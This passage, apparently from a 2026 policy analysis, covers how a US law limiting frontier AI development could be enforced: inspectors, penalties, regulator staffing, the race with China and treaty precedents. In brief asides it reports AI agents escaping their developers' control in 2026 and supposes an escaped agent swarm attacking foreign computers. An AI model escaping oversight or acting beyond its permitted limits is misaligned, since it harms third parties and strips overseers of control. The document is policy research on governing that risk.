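Embedded evaluators can compare the logs with what they see and hear. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site, a precedent that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites. Both groups of inspectors work for the government, whereas today's AI evaluators are on site at the company's invitation.

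Evaluators may learn less from staff as AI does more of the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that people may come to understand so little of the work that they cannot meaningfully oversee it. It cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research and development. An evaluator should therefore ask a team whether it followed the rules and also ask it to explain its latest results.

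Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that meters and logs don't cover. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, Scher reports. The same formula would work badly with small fines. Under California's $1 million maximum penalty, the reward would be at most $300,000, less than the salary Anthropic reportedly advertises for some entry-level jobs. A $365 million penalty would bring a reward of at least $36.5 million.

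| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chipmakers and distributors | Who owns the hardware | What the chips are doing |
| Cloud billing records | Cloud companies | Who rented chips, and for how long | Privately owned clusters |
| Power readings | Utilities, or the regulator's own meter | That a site is probably training a model | Research by AI agents |
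| Data-centre inspection | The regulator | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Sites nobody has declared or found |
| Company logs | The developer | Which model did which work | Anything the company leaves out |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator | Whether practice matches the records | Projects hidden from them |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Secret projects and intent | Cases where nobody speaks up |

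### How ready the tools are

The most ambitious proposal is a meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations and that the owner cannot alter. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, regulators could start relying on the meters between mid-2032 and early 2035.

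Other tools may arrive sooner. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking rules on data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. The think tank IFP wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, where they could test whether the parts work together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools Amodo is building that could, for example, prove that the model a company uses for internal research is one that passed its tests. Amodo says it needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most, so Congress could speed up this work by deciding what it wants to limit.

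A law that took effect in 2027 would have to rely mostly on people to detect breaches. Inspectors can count chips, read logs and interview engineers without new technology. If they cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the government can order the company to switch it off, and inspectors can easily check that it has no power.

### Setting penalties that deter

As in the race game, a penalty deters a company only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the company's gain from the breach. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue and a market value of $100 billion could gain $1 billion by secretly breaking a training limit for a year. The table applies penalties from several laws and bills to this breach, although some were written for other offences.

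| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| EU maximum, 3% of revenue | $300 million | Cannot deter |
| Frontier Act, $1 million a day | $365 million | Cannot deter |
| AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day | $7.3 billion | 14% |
| Loss of authorisation to sell models for a year | Up to $10 billion | 10% |
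| Forced dissolution | $100 billion | 1% |

The first three fines might still deter a company from missing a deadline or filing a report late, since it has little to gain by doing so. They are far too small to deter it from breaking a limit on development.

In theory, the threat of dissolution can deter companies even if the authorities hardly ever catch anyone. The "corporate death penalty" in Sanders and Casar's bill would also cancel the company's charter, according to MeriTalk. But a government may hesitate to destroy a company whose models run in hospitals and banks. If executives think the chance of it doing so is only one in 20, the chance of detection needed to deter them rises from 1% to 20%. Dissolution is also hard to undo. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the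 conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that more certain punishment reduces crime than that more severe punishment does. Several weak sources of evidence can add up to a strong one. If billing records, a power meter and a whistleblower scheme each independently caught half of all breaches, together they would catch seven in eight. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain from a breach would then be enough to deter it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, with six layers of verification that range from devices on the chips to whistleblower programmes.

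Executives must serve prison sentences themselves, whereas shareholders pay a company's fines. The threat of prison works best when the offence is clear. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but engineers may not be able to tell whether a model has a forbidden trait. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is more precise. It requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. An AI law could likewise require an executive to certify the size of each training run and the list of models used in research. For less serious offences, a temporary ban on working in the industry would be a substantial punishment for a well-paid researcher and would avoid the cost and delay of a criminal trial.

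Many companies would obey without being watched closely. Scher guesses that if governments banned frontier research outright, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, partly because investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative. A law that only slowed research would leave more money in the industry and give companies more reason to cheat.

### Surveillance and state power

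Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on research, including monitoring software on employees' computers, lie detectors, sting operations, and government review of papers before publication. Another is to scan people's conversations with AI models. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, so looking for hidden research this way could mean searching the private conversations of much of the world. Scher warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

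The smaller the breaches a law tries to prevent, the more surveillance it needs. A regulator policing training runs above 10²⁶ operations has to watch perhaps a few hundred sites and a small number of companies. A ban on research that needs only eight chips would require monitoring universities and private homes, and would still miss much of that research. This difficulty is a strong reason to leave small-scale research alone, but a weak objection to inspecting the companies that run the largest data centres.

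Some methods also reveal much less than others. A power meter can show that a site is training a model without recording what anyone typed. Scher suggests that software could review a company's code and show inspectors only possible violations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of a cluster's recorded work without revealing customers' data or business secrets to the inspector. Warrants are another safeguard. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in, though they can get one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a particular breach.

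Officials might also use the regulator to take control of AI themselves. The Pentagon's February threat to obtain Anthropic's models makes this a realistic fear. An inspection agency would know each developer's methods and weaknesses, which the military, the intelligence agencies or a president's political allies might want. Congress could keep the agency separate from the defence and intelligence services, and make it a crime to share what inspectors learn for any purpose other than regulation. It did something similar for tax records in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use them against opponents. Such rules cannot stop a government willing to break the law, but officials could cite them when refusing an improper order.

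The public can check some of the evidence without inspectors. LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, a summary of a bill to halt data-centre construction, describes powers for the Energy Department to demand documents and inspect sites, as well as quarterly government reports on energy use. Published energy figures would let outside researchers such as Epoch AI notice a site using far more power than its owner had declared.

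### Staffing a regulator

Estimates of the staff needed to enforce the rules vary widely depending on which existing body is used as a guide. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it does not police anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 employees in 2024 and oversaw 54 power plant sites, or about 52 people per site. At that ratio, overseeing 100 large data centres would take more than 5,000 people, though much of the commission's work, such as regulating nuclear waste and medical isotopes, has no counterpart in AI.

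A rough count of the tasks gives a figure much closer to the British one:

- *Resident inspectors.* Eight developers with six inspectors each need 48 people.
- *Data-centre visits.* If two inspectors spend a week at each of 100 sites four times a year, and each can travel for 40 weeks, the regulator needs 20.
- *Model testing.* Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, somewhat more than the estimate given earlier, and over 200 by the start of 2030. That is about 57 new models a year. If four people test each one for six weeks, the work takes 34.
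- *Records, investigations, legal work and management.* Another 100 people seems a reasonable allowance.

The total is about 200. Licensing would need more because the regulator would have to decide every application on time. A limit on research would also need more because inspectors would have to follow hundreds of projects inside each company.

Recruiting 200 qualified staff may be harder than funding them. The regulator would need machine-learning researchers, chip and network engineers, security specialists and forensic accountants, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Congress has let financial regulators pay more, and could do the same for this one. At an average of $400,000 each, 200 staff would cost $80 million a year. Split among eight developers, that is $10 million each, or 0.1% of a company's revenue if it takes in $10 billion a year.

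## China and the rest of the world

An American law can stop only the developers it reaches, and opponents of a pause argue that China would keep going. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, told a conference in October that "China's not going to stop", MeriTalk reported. President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Bessent thinks that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

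Together these remarks make a serious argument that if the United States stopped and China did not, China would still reach the dangerous capabilities, only a few months later. The danger would remain, a rival government would control the most powerful systems, and the United States would have given up its best means of defence.

Those who cite competition with China disagree about how much regulation it rules out. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on CNN that if Congress rushes to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Guthrie opposes both a moratorium and doing nothing, and he supports requiring companies to be able to shut down a dangerous system.

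### How far China trails

Most of China's leading models are open-weight, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate China's position. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

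The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the general gap at four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a hacking gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

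These estimates compare released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones in private. They also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is different from how long the follower needs to catch up. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". If the leaders now progress twice as fast, a three-month gap contains as much progress as six months used to, and a rival still progressing at the old rate would need six months to reach the leaders' current level.

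Chips are one of two things holding Chinese developers back. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. The developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip has about one twenty-fifth the peak inference speed of Nvidia's Rubin.

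The other is access to American models. In September, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens from these models, which a developer can use for distillation. Several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. American companies have since strengthened their defences, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

It would be unwise to count on Chinese laboratories staying behind the frontier. Moonshot, which had about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 in July, days after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. An MIT researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results.

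### What a six-month pause would do to the lead

Suppose American developers lead by *g* months and stop improving their models for six months. If rivals move at a share *v* of their present speed, the American lead after the pause is *g* − 6*v* months. The speeds in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much export controls could matter.

| Export controls | Rivals' speed | Lead after the pause, from a three-month gap | Lead after the pause, from a seven-month gap |
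|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted | 125% | 4.5 months behind | Half a month behind |
| As they are now | 100% | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| Much tighter | 50% | Level | 4 months ahead |

Export controls would have to be very effective to halve China's speed. If the gap grew from six months to nine over a year, which is possible under Tom's Hardware's highest figure, Chinese developers would still be moving at 75% of the American pace. At that speed, a three-month lead would become a deficit of a month and a half.

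An American pause might itself slow Chinese developers, because those that learn from American models would have nothing new to copy. The United States could also regain the lead afterwards, since its companies would still have far more computing power. But if dangerous capabilities arrived while China was ahead, regaining the lead later might not matter.

The same figures show how long a six-month American pause would keep everyone from surpassing today's best models. With a three-month gap and current controls, nobody would surpass them for the first three months, but Chinese developers would do so in the next three while American developers waited. With a seven-month gap, nobody would surpass them during the full six months. This time is valuable because the leader normally encounters each new danger first, and the companies known to have lost control of agents in the summer of 2026 were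 American.

The objection to a six-month pause is therefore strong if the broad index is the right measure, but much weaker if the main worry is hacking. The objection to a freeze that could last three and a half years is strong in both cases.

### A model of two countries racing

A country might pause out of self-interest even if it does not trust its rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this would happen. Most of them are at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are at the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine the result:

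- *The capability gap.* A bigger lead gives the leader a better chance of finishing first.
- *The winner's advantage.* This runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- *The cost of losing control.* The value of winning safely counts as 1, so a cost of 4 means that a catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both countries suffer it, whoever causes it.
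- *Technological uncertainty.* The less anyone knows about what superintelligence requires, the less a small lead settles the race.

In the model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses first avoids this risk if it wins, but it is less likely to win. The model has four possible outcomes. In "safe harmony" both countries pause, and in "preemption" both race. In "trust" each country will pause if it expects the other to, like the companies that do best by matching each other. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

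Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), and the laggard has a 10% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If both pause, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.10. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance of finishing first rises to about 33%. It wins safely 28.3% of the time and loses control 5.0% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.283 − 0.050 × *C*, where *C* is the harm from losing control. The laggard does better by pausing only if *C* is above about 3.7.

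The table gives the outcome for different values of *C*, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

A wider lead, the aim of export controls, can therefore make a pause more or less likely. If both countries rate the harm from a catastrophe at 3, two equal rivals could agree to pause, but a distant laggard would keep racing. If they rate it at 5, equal rivals would pause only if they trusted each other, but a leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause even without trust, and the laggard would follow. The New Indian Express concludes more simply from the model that a laggard stops when it fears catastrophe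 more, not when it has fewer chips. That is right about the laggard, but it omits that a secure lead reassures the leader.

A government's beliefs matter as much as its hardware. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a winner's advantage of 1, and calling the danger a hoax implies that *C* is near zero. In the model, a government that believed both would race against an equal rival whether or not the rival raced. If it had a 90% chance of winning, it would race only if the rival did, because hurrying could spoil a likely win. If the winner's advantage were 0.7, the distant laggard's threshold would fall from 3.7 to about 2.3.

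The model is greatly simplified. It has only two countries, each of which moves once and behaves like a single rational person. Both know the size of the gap and agree on how bad losing control would be, and the race ends when one of them wins. The researchers chose the 15% figure after looking at expert surveys, although The New Indian Express calls it a survey median.

"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here, because a country that pauses can still finish first. The choice resembles slow, careful development more than a halt, so the results support pacing more than a ban. The evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes largely from American polls, Western-led summits and an executive order that Trump has revoked, so little can be inferred from it about Beijing's views.

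### What Beijing seems to want

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only the US government appears to be promoting a race to superintelligence. But some Chinese companies are clearly in one. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". That suggests China is determined not to lose, which is a different aim from winning outright and may make it easier to negotiate with.

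China's leaders talk about control more than speed. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said AI should always remain "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing, but a country can endorse human control without slowing down. Trump, who had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed.

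In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. Such a law would show that China is willing to restrain its own developers, though it could require careful testing without limiting AI progress at all.

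### What governments have agreed

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Trump said the leaders had spent little time on AI.

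The channel could still be useful if a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, because a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Bessent, who had proposed the notification system, later conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

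Other governments and the UN have made broader proposals. In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

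| Measure | Who takes part | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and talks | United States and China | No published duty to report an incident or slow down |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No; it has no deadlines or common risk limits |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | No; countries have not agreed to it |
| UN framework | Proposed for all countries | No; it does not exist yet |
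| Chinese AI legislation | Developers in China | Not until China adopts it |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes |

Lawmakers passed the only binding measure in the table without waiting for the United States or China. The law covers Chinese developers that sell in Europe, but it does not require anyone to pause training.

### Lessons from nuclear treaties

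In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance, because they could not agree on inspections. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Even so, the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the harm that had most alarmed the public.

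An AI treaty could start by covering only very large training runs, which, like nuclear tests in the atmosphere, are easier to detect from outside. Research by AI agents is as hard to detect as an underground test. Such a treaty would push work towards that research, but it could still slow the biggest jumps in capability.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union added more warheads. A cap on training compute would similarly tempt developers to put their effort into better algorithms. The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for using SALT as the model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which satellites cannot measure. The criticism is fair for a treaty that relies on satellites alone. However, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles,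 American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. Placing inspectors at data centres would be closer to that arrangement than to SALT.

### Whether developers would move abroad

A company facing an American pause might try to train its next model in another country. It could not easily move its data centres, and a new site of several hundred megawatts takes years to build. But some foreign capacity already exists. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the restrictions on renting to Chinese companies have left spare computing power in Asia.

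Congress can make moving abroad much less attractive to AI developers. A law could cover training anywhere by an American company or a subsidiary it controls, so it would still apply if the company opened a foreign office. The US government also controls exports of the chips a relocated developer would need. There is a precedent for rules that apply to Americans abroad, because in 2022 the government restricted what American citizens could do to help China make advanced chips. A developer that gave up its American ownership could escape some of these rules, but it would risk losing its chips, its investors and its largest market.

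The risk that companies will relocate is therefore a weak objection to audits, which cost far less than moving, and to a pause of a few months, which would end before a new site was ready. It is a stronger objection to a freeze with no end date, because founders could start their companies elsewhere and other governments would have time to build data centres to attract them.

### Acting alone, conditionally or together

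The case for the United States acting alone is strongest for rules that barely affect the American lead over China. Incident reports, audits and containment standards take staff time, but they do not stop training. Security rules can even protect the lead, because a rival that steals a model's parameters closes the gap at once. Acting alone also gives American diplomats a working inspection system to offer other countries as an example.

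Sanders and Casar would go much further without waiting for other countries. Their bill would freeze advanced AI development at home and direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. A freeze might persuade China that the United States is serious, but it would also give China a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up.

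A conditional law would tie American restraint to what others do. In 1992 Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. The condition gave the United States a way out, but did not force it to take it, and when India and Pakistan tested in 1998 it did not resume. An AI law could contain either of these clauses:

- *A starting condition.* "The pause begins when the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent limit and that inspectors can check it."
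- *A release condition.* "The pause ends when the best foreign model is less than four months behind the best American one."

The starting condition protects the lead completely, but it lets China decide whether a pause ever happens. Under the release condition, a seven-month gap would allow a three-month pause if rivals kept their present speed, or a six-month pause if export controls halved that speed. A three-month gap would allow no pause. Congress would have to name the index in the statute, because the broad measure and the cyber measure now lead to opposite results. Neither measure would include models that foreign developers kept secret, so the president would also need the power to end the pause based on intelligence reports.

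The Supreme Court has long accepted laws that depend on foreign conduct. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), for example, it upheld a law that let the president impose a tariff after finding that another country's duties were unfair.

Waiting for a treaty is attractive because a treaty could bind both leading countries at the same time. Neither would lose ground to the other, and a long pause would become much less dangerous. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a more modest start, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But negotiators took nearly five years to produce the 1963 test ban and two and a half to produce SALT I. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes significant global cooperation as unlikely before a major incident.

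Lawmakers can require audits, incident reporting and security standards at home immediately, because China's choices hardly change the value of these rules. China's choices matter most for a pause that would last longer than the gap with China, so such a pause should wait for a verified agreement or at least include a condition for lifting it. The domestic rules would also produce the records and trained inspectors that any such agreement would need.
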